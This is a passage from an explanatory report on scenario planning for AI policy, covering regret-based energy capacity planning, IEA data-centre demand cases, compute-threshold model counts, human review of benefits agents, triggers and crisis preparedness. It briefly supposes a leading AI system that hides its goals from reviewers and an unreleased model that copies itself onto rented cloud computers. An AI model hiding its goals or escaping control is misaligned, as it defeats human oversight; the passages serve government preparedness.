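Of the three sizes in the scenarios, 12 GW is clearly the best by this rule. The ministry can do slightly better with a size that matches none of them. As it builds less than 12 GW, its regret falls if demand is low and rises if demand is high, and the maximum is smallest where the two are equal:

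c_idle × (capacity − low) = c_short × (high − capacity).

With bounds of 4 and 12 GW, this gives capacity − 4 = 5 × (12 − capacity), so the ministry should build about 10.7 GW. Its maximum regret is then about 6.7.

This calculation uses only the bounds and the two costs, not the 6 GW scenario, so whoever sets the upper bound has a great deal of influence over the plan. The answer is five-sixths of the way from the lower bound to the upper one. The quantile rule would give the same answer if every level of demand between 4 and 12 GW were equally likely, which the ministry may not believe.

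Regret is still a better guide than worst-case cost. Suppose high demand also raises electricity prices, which costs the country 50 whatever the ministry builds. Minimising the worst-case cost would then mean planning only for the high-demand scenario and building 12 GW. The extra 50 doesn't affect regret, because no plan could have avoided it, so minimising regret still gives 10.7 GW.

### Paying for the option to expand

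All four plans in the table fix the capacity in advance. The ministry could instead build 6 GW and pay 1 unit to reserve land and grid capacity for 6 GW more. If demand turns out high, it builds the rest, but some of the power arrives late, which costs 4 units.

If demand is 4 GW, 2 GW stand idle and the reservation is unnecessary, so the regret is 3. If demand is 6 GW, the regret is 1, for the reservation. If demand is 12 GW, the regret is 5, with 1 for the reservation and 4 for the delay. This is the plan's maximum regret, compared with 6.7 for the best fixed size.

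The option is valuable because it lets the ministry wait for information before spending most of the money. Building 10.7 GW protects against high demand but leaves 6.7 GW idle if demand is low. The reservation gives better protection for 1 unit. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that, in AI policy generally, even sound static investments won't be enough if progress speeds up.

With these numbers, the ministry should buy the option only if its price plus the cost of using it late is less than 6.7. Otherwise, it should build 10.7 GW at once. The price should include the harm to anyone else who wanted the land or the connection, such as a factory or a housing estate that has to wait while the ministry holds 6 GW in reserve.

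The option is also a poor buy when the range is narrow. If the upper bound were 7 GW, the best fixed size would be 6.5 GW, with a maximum regret of 2.5. The staged plan's regret would exceed 2.5 at 4 GW of demand.

The reservation is useless if the ministry can't expand in time, and estimates of how long expansion takes have changed quickly. REGlobal's *Energy for AI*, an extract from a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists solar panels and gas turbines as the only reliable sources that developers can build in one to two years, ideally. Wind farms often take around five years because of permits, and large nuclear plants take about a decade or more. A year later, *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a peer reviewer of that report, gave lead times of five years for gas turbines and two to three for transformers. A ministry that reserved only land and grid rights in 2026,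 then ordered turbines in 2028 when demand began to look high, would get them in 2033. To keep gas as an option for 2030, it would also have had to reserve a place in the manufacturer's queue.

The ministry could also reduce regret by making a shortage less harmful. The IEA suggests non-firm grid connections, under which a data centre is connected sooner in return for cutting its use when the grid is short of power. If this reduced the cost of a missing gigawatt from 5 to 2, the best fixed size would be 9.3 GW and its maximum regret 5.3, almost as low as the staged plan's 5. The delay in the staged plan would probably cost less too, so the ministry would have good reason to combine staging with non-firm connections.

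### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

The staged plan has a maximum regret of 5 across the three scenarios, but its regret can be higher at demand levels between them. This happens if the ministry has to build the extra 6 GW as a single block and demand turns out to be 8 GW. If it doesn't expand, it is 2 GW short and its regret is 11, including the reservation. If it does expand, its regret is 9, made up of 1 for the reservation, 4 for the delay and 4 for the 4 GW that stand idle. Both figures are higher than the maximum regret from building 12 GW at the start. A fixed plan's regret is always greatest at one of the bounds, so testing the bounds is enough to find its maximum.

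Robust decision making is a method for finding such weaknesses. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 RAND book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts run a plan through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions, often hundreds or thousands. They find the conditions in which it performs badly, change the plan to deal with them, and repeat. They aim for a robust plan that performs acceptably in all the futures considered, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

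A small version of the test fits in a table. Nine values for demand, from 4 to 12 GW, and four for the cost of delay give 36 futures. Each cell shows the staged plan's regret if the ministry makes the better choice about whether to expand.

| Delay cost | 4 GW | 5 GW | 6 GW | 7 GW | 8 GW | 9 GW | 10 GW | 11 GW | 12 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
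| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The plan counts as failing if its regret is above 8, the most regret that building 12 GW outright can produce. By this definition, it fails in 9 of the 36 futures. It never fails at 4 or 6 GW, and at 12 GW it fails only when delay is very costly.

Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described in a 2010 paper, turns such failures into scenarios. A search algorithm looks for simple conditions that most of the failures have in common. In the table, the plan fails in all six futures that meet the condition "demand of 8 to 10 GW and a delay cost of at least 6", but this condition misses three of the nine failures. The looser condition "demand of at least 8 GW and a delay cost of at least 6" includes eight of the nine failures, along with two futures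 in which the plan succeeds. Bryant and Lempert call the share of all failures that a condition includes its coverage, and the share of its futures that are failures its density. Analysts usually have to trade coverage against density while keeping the condition short enough for a minister to understand.

In the resulting scenario, demand grows moderately and expansion is slow. A workshop about the extremes of AI progress would not have produced it. The scenario also suggests building the reserve in three blocks of 2 GW. If the ministry could do this at no extra cost, the staged plan would fail in only five futures, all with a delay cost of 8. The ministry would then learn more from asking turbine makers about delivery dates than from commissioning another forecast of AI capability.

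The Government Office for Science wrote scenarios for policy teams to test any plan against. Scenario discovery instead starts with one plan and produces scenarios for that plan alone, so departments can't share them as a common baseline. A ministry about to spend billions on a grid would probably want both kinds of scenario.

The method depends on analysts' choices, and a large number of computer runs can make those choices look more objective than they are. For example, if the analysts defined failure as a regret above 6.7, the maximum for the best fixed size, the original staged plan would fail in 14 futures. The share of futures in which a plan fails isn't a probability, since the table gives each future the same weight only because someone chose evenly spaced values. The computer also varies only what the analysts put into the model. This model has no geography, so it can't show whether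 the ministry has built its power lines in the wrong place.

### The International Energy Agency's four cases

The IEA, which advises governments on energy, needs a range that many countries can use for many decisions. It built four cases for data centres in *Energy demand from AI*, which starts from industry projections of server shipments and varies the uptake of AI, the efficiency of hardware and software, and bottlenecks in the energy sector. The figures are global, in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

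| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | AI adoption is slower than expected, and local bottlenecks and tight supply chains delay construction | about 700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | People use AI as much as in the Base Case, but software, hardware and buildings become efficient faster | about 970 TWh |
| Base | Server shipments follow near-term industry projections, allowing for limits on demand and supply | about 1,200 TWh |
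| Lift-Off | AI adoption is stronger, supply chains hold up better, and developers are more flexible about where and how they run data centres | over 1,700 TWh |

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024. By 2030, consumption reaches 945 TWh in the Base Case, an average draw of about 108 GW, and roughly triple the 2024 level in Lift-Off. In Headwinds, growth stops after 2030 at around 700 TWh. The highest case is less than twice the lowest in 2030 but about 2.4 times the lowest in 2035, which fits the IEA's remark that uncertainty widens after 2030.

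Like the Bank of England's usual forecasts, this is a central forecast with departures from it, and the central figure of 945 TWh has become the number that people quote. The cases are more useful than "low, medium and high" because the two low ones have different causes. AI is as useful and widespread in High Efficiency as in the Base Case, but falls short of expectations in Headwinds. A grid operator might respond to both by building less, but a ministry of labour would need to prepare for a very different economy in each.

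The cases mostly leave out combinations. High Efficiency uses about a fifth less electricity than the Base Case. The same saving would lower consumption in 2035 from 700 TWh to about 570 in Headwinds, and to about 1,400 in Lift-Off. Headwinds already includes some efficiency gains, so 570 TWh may be too low, but consumption could still fall below 700. A planner who wanted a lower bound for a regret calculation would need to consider a case in which AI falls short of expectations and chips also improve quickly.

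In 2026 the IEA hardly changed its central projection. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. Use grew by 17 per cent in 2025 across all data centres and by 50 per cent in AI-focused ones. Total use would have to grow by about 14 per cent a year after 2025 to reach the 2030 projection.

One year is too short to test a projection for 2030, so a revision of only 5 TWh doesn't show that the forecast is good. The total also combines large movements in opposite directions. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. At the same time, users are moving to reasoning, video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If either trend ran slightly faster than expected for a few years, demand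 would be far from the projected 950 TWh, unless something else limited it.

In the short run, chip supply limits what developers can install. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. It concludes that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term cases less likely, even though investment and project pipelines have surged. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that the only significant change to the projections was a lower near-term path for Lift-Off. The IEA thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its earlier cases, because companies are spending heavily to remove the bottlenecks and energy-intensive uses are spreading.

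A lower ceiling for the next few years reduces the regret of building a modest amount now, and a higher one later raises the value of being able to add more in the early 2030s, so both favour building in stages. But these ceilings are worldwide, and a national planner can't just scale them down, because one country could still face a rush of projects that developers had moved from places with longer queues.

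The IEA also looks for results that hold in all four of its cases. In each one, according to its *Energy supply for AI*, renewables meet most of the additional demand from data centres up to 2035, while fossil fuels stay important for the surge before 2030. A government could therefore treat faster permits for wind and solar as useful in every case, though with some caution. The cases differ in how much electricity data centres need, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they come from one modelling exercise, and an error in the cost or building time of renewables could affect all four.

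### Britain's target of 6 GW

Governments often set a single target rather than a range. Britain's target in its 2025 compute roadmap is 6 GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, three times the existing capacity, according to RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*.

The 6 GW target seems to be close to what high demand would require, rather than a central estimate. The McKinsey high-demand projection that the government published reaches 13.6 GW in 2035. If the load from computing equipment grew along that path at a constant rate from its 2024 level, about 20 per cent a year, it would be roughly 5.4 GW in 2030. Cooling and other on-site equipment would bring the total to 6 GW or more.

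Building well above the middle of the range could be sensible. A missing gigawatt is five times as costly as an idle one, so both the quantile rule and minimax regret lead to a plan that high. But if 6 GW already includes this insurance and an official adds another safety margin, the country will pay for it twice.

A target also changes what counts as success. If demand in 2030 were 4 GW and the country had 4 GW, its regret would be zero, yet it would have missed a 6 GW target. If it had 6 GW, it would meet the target with a third of the capacity idle. If demand were 12 GW, the same 6 GW would still meet the target but supply only half of what was needed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* judged in 2025 that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW at the pace it was then building. Whether that matters depends on demand, which the target doesn't measure. Counting applications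 wouldn't settle the question either, because many proposed schemes are speculative. Those in Britain could need 50 GW in total, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

The AI Growth Zones could make the plan more flexible. RCR Wireless says each is planned to have at least 500 megawatts, and the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* update a year later counted five. Five zones of the minimum size would total 2.5 gigawatts. If the government secured land and grid connections for all of them but let each expand only as customers signed up, the result would resemble the staged plan, in small blocks. Private developers would pay for most of the idle buildings if demand fell short. Other electricity customers could have to pay for unused power lines, so the government should count that cost even though it is outside its own budget.

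The roadmap's public computing target depends on the capability trajectory in a different way. The government plans to spend over £1 billion on making the AI Research Resource, a set of supercomputers that researchers can use free of charge, 20 times larger by 2030. Its capacity would then be 420 AI exaFLOP, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations a second. If the whole resource ran at 40 per cent of that speed, which is an assumption about how efficiently researchers could use it, a training run of a given size would take this long:

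| Size of training run | Time on the whole AI Research Resource |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 1 week |
| 10^27 operations | 10 weeks |
| 10^28 operations | 1.9 years |
| 10^29 operations | 19 years |

The last row is about the size of Epoch AI's ceiling for the largest training run in 2030. If growth stalls early, public researchers could use a £1 billion facility to reproduce something close to the leading models. If growth continues to the ceiling, they could only use it to study other people's models and train small ones. The facility may be worth having in either case, but a department that justified it by the need to train leading models domestically would be assuming one of the slowest scenarios without saying so.

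### How many models a legal threshold will catch

A regulator enforcing a legal threshold on training compute faces the same planning problem, because it has to hire staff before it knows how many models the law will cover. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule, used a threshold of 10^26 to define "controlled models". The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration moved to rescind it that May. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed these and other thresholds.

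They first project the world's total AI computing, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. That rate combines observed growth of 6.3-fold with another analyst's forecast of 3.4-fold, and they chose to give the forecast three times as much weight. For 2025 and 2026, they assign 40 per cent of the computing to training released models, and for later years 30 per cent, then divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They run the projection 1,000 times with varied inputs to get a median and a 90 per cent interval for each year.

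| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 operations | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 operations | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. A regulator that hired enough staff to oversee that many models and then kept its staff constant would fall behind in any of these scenarios.

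The table counts all the models released so far, but much of a regulator's work comes from new ones. Subtracting each 2027 figure from the one for 2028 gives 48 new models above 10^25 on the median path, 27 on the low one and 105 on the high one. These differences are approximate, because a scenario at the 5th percentile in one year needn't be at the 5th percentile in the next. If each new model takes one member of staff a year to assess (an invented figure), the regulator might need anything from 27 to 105 assessors, not counting anyone who monitors the older models.

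Unlike a power planner, the agency doesn't have to choose one number years ahead. It could hire about 50 permanent staff and agree terms in advance with outside evaluators, who would let it expand if the workload grew, much as reserved land lets the energy ministry add capacity later. This works only if the evaluators exist and aren't already working for the developers, and specialists take time to train. The agency will also be able to tell from the count at the end of 2026 roughly which scenario is happening, two years before the largest workload arrives.

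The regulator could also ask for a higher threshold, which the EU AI Office has the power to set. This would reduce the work less than the table suggests. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would halve the median total for 2028, from 165 to 81, but would cut new models that year only from 48 to 34. By then most new models near the frontier would exceed both thresholds, so the change would mainly remove older and smaller models that the regulator has already assessed.

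The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. Kumar and Manning found that all the counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within their model's 90 per cent intervals, and they regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast. The evidence is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from the same years, and some of the tests were very easy, such as predicting that no model would exceed 10^25 operations in 2020. In another model they cite, training accounts for 90 per cent of AI computing in 2024 and 70 per cent in 2028, more than double their own assumption. If those shares were right, the number of models could be well above their main forecast.

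The underlying database misses some models because it lists only notable ones. It implies 20 new models above 10^23 operations in 2022, whereas the UK government's compute annex counted 30. Kumar and Manning expect the gap to be smaller close to the frontier, where few models go unnoticed. Their forecast could also be too high for any one regulator, because it includes models that developers release only in other countries. It could also be too low, because a company that modifies another company's model may become a provider. These problems make 306 a poor upper bound for a staffing plan, even though it is the top of a 90 per cent interval.

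The workload would be much steadier if the law instead covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, because the threshold would rise with the frontier. The median would be 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 7 to 35 in 2028. The number would still depend on how many companies can afford to compete. If the largest run uses half of a year's total training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, but up to 20 can if it uses a twentieth.

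The scenarios show when a moving threshold would be the wrong choice. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off, the worst danger comes from the leading system, which such a threshold always covers. In Open Frontier, much of the danger comes from models that anyone can download, some of which may be well behind the frontier. A model trained with 10^26 operations would drop out of scope once someone had trained another with more than 10^27, although it would be no less useful to a criminal than before. Kumar and Manning base the choice of threshold on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier. A regulator unsure which scenario to expect could use the moving threshold to decide which new models to assess, and keep a few basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, for every model above a fixed threshold.

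## Testing deployment rules and setting triggers

A department can rewrite a rule about using AI much faster than an energy ministry can build a power line, so the rule doesn't have to suit every future. But officials need to know which futures would make it useless or harmful, and how they would notice in time to change it. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for testing a policy: backcasting, stress testing and considering shocks.

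Suppose a benefits department uses AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to decide claims, and a caseworker has to approve each decision before it takes effect.

In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. This department might want claimants in 2030 to get a correct decision within a day and to be able to ask a person to reconsider it. It would then need trained appeals staff by 2029 and, before that, contracts that give it access to the agents' records. It would also have to measure how often caseworkers get claims wrong now, because once agents prepare every case, it will be too late to collect a baseline for judging whether they improved anything. The office asks teams to separate the steps that the UK controls from those it can only influence. The department controls its staffing and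 contracts, but it can only influence how much a foreign developer discloses about a model.

To stress test the rule, officials work through how it would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what the department would have to change now to keep it working. They also consider shocks, asking what would happen if a policy they rely on failed, a trend they expect to continue stopped, or something wholly unexpected happened. For example, caseworkers might miss most of the agents' errors, the supplier might withdraw its model, or criminals might learn to hijack the agents. Any of these could happen whether AI progress is slow or fast, so the department should test the rule against each shock in more than one scenario.

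### A benefits rule under three capability trajectories

Suppose the department decides 10,000 claims a day. A proper check takes 12 minutes, so a caseworker with six hours for checking can approve 30 claims a day, and the department needs about 333 caseworkers. The error rates below are also invented, but they follow the office's three capability trajectories, in which AI becomes steadily more reliable.

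| AI progress by 2030 | Agents' errors a day | Share that caseworkers catch | Errors that reach claimants each day | How often one caseworker meets an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has slowed | 500 (5%) | 80% | 100 | More than once a day |
| Has continued | 50 (0.5%) | 40% | 30 | Every 7 working days |
| Has taken off | 5 (0.05%) | 10% | 4 or 5 | Every 67 working days |

If progress slows, the rule is worthwhile because the caseworkers prevent 400 errors a day. In this scenario, AI systems still need people to step in occasionally, and skilled people remain better at sensitive judgements.

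If progress continues, the same 333 people prevent only 20 errors a day. The table assumes that they become less attentive because they rarely find anything wrong. The office's narratives make this plausible. In Augmented Growth, reliance on AI erodes many workers' skills, and in Transformation Economy, people override AI less and less. The department might help claimants more by moving most of the caseworkers to appeals.

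If progress takes off, caseworkers prevent one error every two days. In the Take-Off scenario, people keep formal sign-off on important decisions but almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The low error rate is also misleading, because the leading system in that scenario hides its goals. If such a system ran the agents, caseworkers would be least likely to catch the most important errors.

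The result depends on both capability and the number of claims. Unemployment is stable in Augmented Growth but reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy. If claims doubled, the department would need 667 caseworkers, or each check would have to take six minutes. The rule could therefore create a backlog in Transformation Economy even though the agents are as accurate as in Augmented Growth.

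A better rule might require caseworkers to approve only refusals and reductions, plus a random sample of awards. If a fifth of claims end in a refusal or reduction and the sample is 500 a day, the department needs about 83 caseworkers. It could also plant known errors among the cases and record how many the caseworkers catch. This test would show whether human approval still worked if AI progress slowed or continued, but it would be less reliable in Take-Off, where the agents' real errors might be much harder to spot than the planted ones.

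### Policies that depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are worth having in every scenario from those that make sense only if advanced AI arrives early or late. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Officials who impose strict near-term safety requirements are assuming an early date, and those who take a wait-and-see approach to jobs are assuming a late one. They should state these assumptions openly so that they know what to reconsider when the evidence changes.

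Measuring errors in benefit decisions is useful in every scenario, while requiring a person to approve every decision is useful only if agents make mistakes that people can spot. Even when a policy is worthwhile in every scenario, the right size for it can vary. The regulator with a compute threshold needed evaluators under all its projections, but it might have needed 27 or 105 of them.

The evidence that should prompt action also differs by subject. Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to demonstrated capability, so they conclude that governments need access to models before release. Officials also have to consider practical obstacles, since a new ability may help defenders as much as attackers.

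Sarma and colleagues would let labour measures wait for observed changes in the labour market, but they want governments to prepare earlier because retraining programmes, portable benefits and money for unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. They concede that a gradual response would be too slow if AI displaced workers suddenly. This happens in Transformation Economy, where large shifts in employment begin in 2029. A government that started legislating when it first saw the job losses would probably still be legislating in 2030.

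Some people argue that governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive early, because if it came later, they would still have useful evaluators and monitoring systems. Sarma and colleagues object that money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, and that hasty rules can cripple defensive uses of existing AI. In the benefits example, a ban on agents until 2030 would protect claimants from errors that might never occur, but people who now wait weeks for a decision would keep waiting.

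Yet they also advise governments to assume the shorter plausible timelines when planning for security. This is consistent with their objection if the assumption applies to preparation and not to restrictions. They justify it by comparing the harm of being caught unprepared with the fairly small cost of building evaluation capacity too early. An early ban could cost far more, so it needs its own justification. They add that many preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, which is a reason to start with those that governments can finish quickly.

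### Triggers and lead times

A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that starts a policy response or a review. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these milestones. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to set in advance, people argue about what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and responses depend on unforeseen circumstances.

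The two positions are compatible if a trigger starts a review but does not fix the response in advance. However, the history is weak evidence against automatic responses, because governments had generally not attached any response to those milestones. The history could even be a reason to commit to a response in advance, since a review can also end without action.

AI companies already use automatic thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", under which a company takes specified safety measures once a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. They point out that the companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also warn that disagreement about thresholds can prevent governments from acting together, as it has in climate negotiations.

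Even a concrete trigger needs a precise definition. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours. If the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate keeps doubling every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach 80 hours around September 2027. A trigger that required 80 per cent success, where horizons are about a fifth as long, would be met about 16 months later, in early 2029.

The trigger for AI research is harder to observe because companies hold most of the data. It could also go off without any acceleration, since Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

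Some indicators stop being useful quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a test on which leading models performed well below experts. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

OpenAI's risk levels suggest how little time a trigger might provide. The company launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February as the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). About seven months later, in September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the higher level, "Critical". By comparison, the EU AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window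 for AI governance*.

This is a single interval between levels that one company defined. OpenAI applied "High" as a precaution, so the model may not have fully reached that level, and the real interval may be shorter. The AI Act also covers far more than one dangerous capability, and a government could pass a narrow amendment or issue an emergency order much faster. Still, a government that waited for "High" before starting on a law of that size would have been more than two years late for "Critical". It could have used powers it already had during the seven months.

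A trigger therefore has to go off early enough to leave time for the response. If capability grows along a steady trend, the right level is

trigger level = level at which the response must be ready × 2^(−response time / doubling time).

Suppose a safeguard has to be in place when the time horizon reaches 160 hours.

| Time needed for the response | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 131 days |
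|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 145 hours | 136 hours |
| 1 year | 49 hours | 23 hours |
| 3 years | 4.5 hours | 30 minutes |

The horizon was already about 12 hours in February 2026, so a law that takes three years to pass would have been late on either trend. A department that can respond in a month can wait until the capability is close, and its trigger hardly depends on which trend it believes.

Automatic responses make most sense when they are cheap and easy to reverse. For example, the benefits department could decide that if caseworkers catch fewer than 70 per cent of the planted errors in a month, a senior official has 30 days to change the rule. If the official does nothing, the agents stop issuing refusals. The department would need enough planted errors to keep false alarms rare. If caseworkers catch 75 per cent of errors on average, a test with 50 planted errors would set off the trigger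 by chance in about one month in six. With 400, this would happen in about one month in 100.

### From a crisis scenario to a list of requirements

A trigger is of little use if the government can't carry out the response. In their paper on crisis preparedness, Mengesha and colleagues turn scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do, which they call capabilities. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model by cutting off its computing power.

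In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can work out what it would need by asking who would detect the copy, which agency would take charge, whom that agency would consult and what legal powers it would need.

To illustrate the rating procedure, suppose the model escapes on Monday, the developer tells the government on Wednesday, and by Saturday there are copies on machines in several countries. The raters look for the earliest moment at which three conditions hold: the scenario has created a need to cut off the computing power, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The need exists from Monday, but the government doesn't know until Wednesday, so the raters judge the effects of a cut-off on Wednesday, including any harm to customers who share the machines.

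They also judge whether a competent government could improvise the action before the situation got worse, which in this example means before Saturday. A government could telephone a cloud company within three days, but it could hardly pass a law compelling the company to obey. It would therefore need to prepare in advance a legal power to order a shutdown, an agency authorised to use that power, round-the-clock contacts at cloud companies, and agreements with the countries that host the machines.

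In the pilot, the research team judged that governments would need to prepare nearly all of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what governments could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control over AI, but only 36 per cent for cyber-attacks, where existing institutions could do more.

The pilot also shows a problem with funding only the top-ranked capabilities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had only the top five would still fail. It would do better to choose a few scenarios and prepare everything that each one requires. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with steps that need few resources, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist.

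They also compared their crises with the UK's five scenarios. Every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but Slow Burn was compatible with only about 14 per cent of the crises. A government that expected slow progress might therefore see little reason to pay for the more expensive preparations. The method doesn't include triggers for such spending, so governments would have to set them separately.

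### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a simpler test. Anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next. If they can't write one, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

Writing the story can show that a proposal is little more than an appealing slogan, or that it depends on a poor comparison with the past. For example, governments have often retrained workers whose jobs disappeared, but anyone writing a story in which AI can do all knowledge work has to explain which jobs the retrained workers would take and how long those would last. Writing a story can also expose a gap in the plan. When the AI Futures Project wrote one in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, the group realised that much of the technology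 for verifying the agreement did not exist, and added a crash programme to the story to develop it.

Another common flaw is that somebody in the story acts against their own interests for no apparent reason. The benefits rule has this problem. If a caseworker has to approve 30 claims a day and her manager judges her by the size of the backlog, she has a good reason to approve each claim in two minutes instead of 12. The earlier calculation was based on the assumption that she would check each claim properly, so it couldn't reveal this weakness. To write a convincing story, the department would have to change how it judges its staff.

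The test has limits. A writer can usually find some future that suits a favourite policy, and a detailed story can make that future seem more likely than it is. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a story can create false confidence and that relying on a single one is dangerous, and it says a plausible story isn't enough to show that a policy is good. The department could reduce these problems by asking a critic to write a second story in which the rule fails. A story also doesn't show how often something will go wrong, so it can't replace the calculation.

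### The health department's three scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care used the UK scenarios to test its existing strategies. It kept most of the critical uncertainties but assumed that AI capability would be high. According to a Government Office for Science case study, the department reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, so the strategic question was how the UK health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from it.

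The department defined the other uncertainties in terms specific to health. Access meant whether the health system had the infrastructure to use AI widely and whom it would depend on. Security meant whether governance could manage risks without making the UK less competitive. Adoption covered how deeply the system used AI and whether it became locked in to particular suppliers, and global cooperation included whether the UK would build or buy its AI.

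The department then selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to create more extreme conditions. For each, it examined readiness, economic value and competitive position, then the effects on health services, social care, patients, staff and equity. In interviews, clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector commented on whether the scenarios were credible and what they had left out. The department analysed the interviews systematically and revised the scenarios.

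Its focus on deployment is sensible because a health service has little influence over how fast AI improves. But this doesn't justify leaving out the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. AI improves substantially even in those two, so advanced AI exists in all five scenarios.

The two scenarios the department left out, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, would have tested deployment most directly. The three selected scenarios all score 4 or 5 for adoption, while Slow Burn scores 1 and Open Frontier 3. In both omitted scenarios, public attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare. Many start-ups also collapse in Slow Burn, which could leave hospitals with software that nobody maintains.

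The National Health Service (NHS) could realistically be slow to deploy AI. The UK government's 10-Year Health Plan describes the service as "behind the technological curve" and promises to move it to the front. HTN's *DHSC publishes impact statement on 10-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Social Care expects the single patient record, which is meant to combine each patient's information, to take several years. A better model wouldn't make up for that delay if the AI system needed the record to work well.

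Other health planners have asked experts about disappointing outcomes. For The Strategy Unit's *10-Year Productivity Forecast for the English NHS* (2025), each expert gave a range for annual productivity growth, from a "surprisingly low" value at the 10th percentile to a "surprisingly high" one at the 90th. The health department could similarly add a scenario in which AI is very capable but the patient record is late and hospitals use little AI. It could then keep its assumption about capability and still find out which of its plans depend on rapid adoption.

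## How scenarios drift toward what stakeholders want

The health department said openly which of the UK's scenarios it had left out. Many other choices in building a scenario set are harder to see, and the people who make them often care about the result. A data-centre developer may supply the demand figures, a ministry may help decide which futures are plausible, and a press office may suggest a more encouraging title. Preference drift is the movement of forecasts or scenarios toward what sponsors, contributors or users want to be true. If several people each settle a doubtful point the way they prefer, the set can move a long way without containing a false statement.

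### What happens when one bound moves

The energy ministry's scenarios ran from 4 to 12 GW of demand, with a cost of 1 for each idle gigawatt and 5 for each missing one. To minimize its largest possible regret, the ministry would build about 10.7 GW. Suppose that the finance ministry, which would have to pay, now calls 12 GW alarmist, and the group agrees to lower the highest plausible demand to 8 GW without any new evidence about how likely each outcome is.

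The regret-minimising capacity is a weighted average of the two bounds:

capacity = (c_idle × low + c_short × high) / (c_idle + c_short).

With an upper bound of 8 GW, this gives (4 + 40) / 6, or about 7.3 GW.

| | Upper bound of 12 GW | Upper bound of 8 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to build | 10.7 GW | 7.3 GW |
| Maximum regret within the bounds | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Regret if demand reaches 12 GW | 6.7 | 23.3 |

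The smaller plan's maximum regret is half as large, but it looks safer only because the group has removed the future in which that plan does worst.

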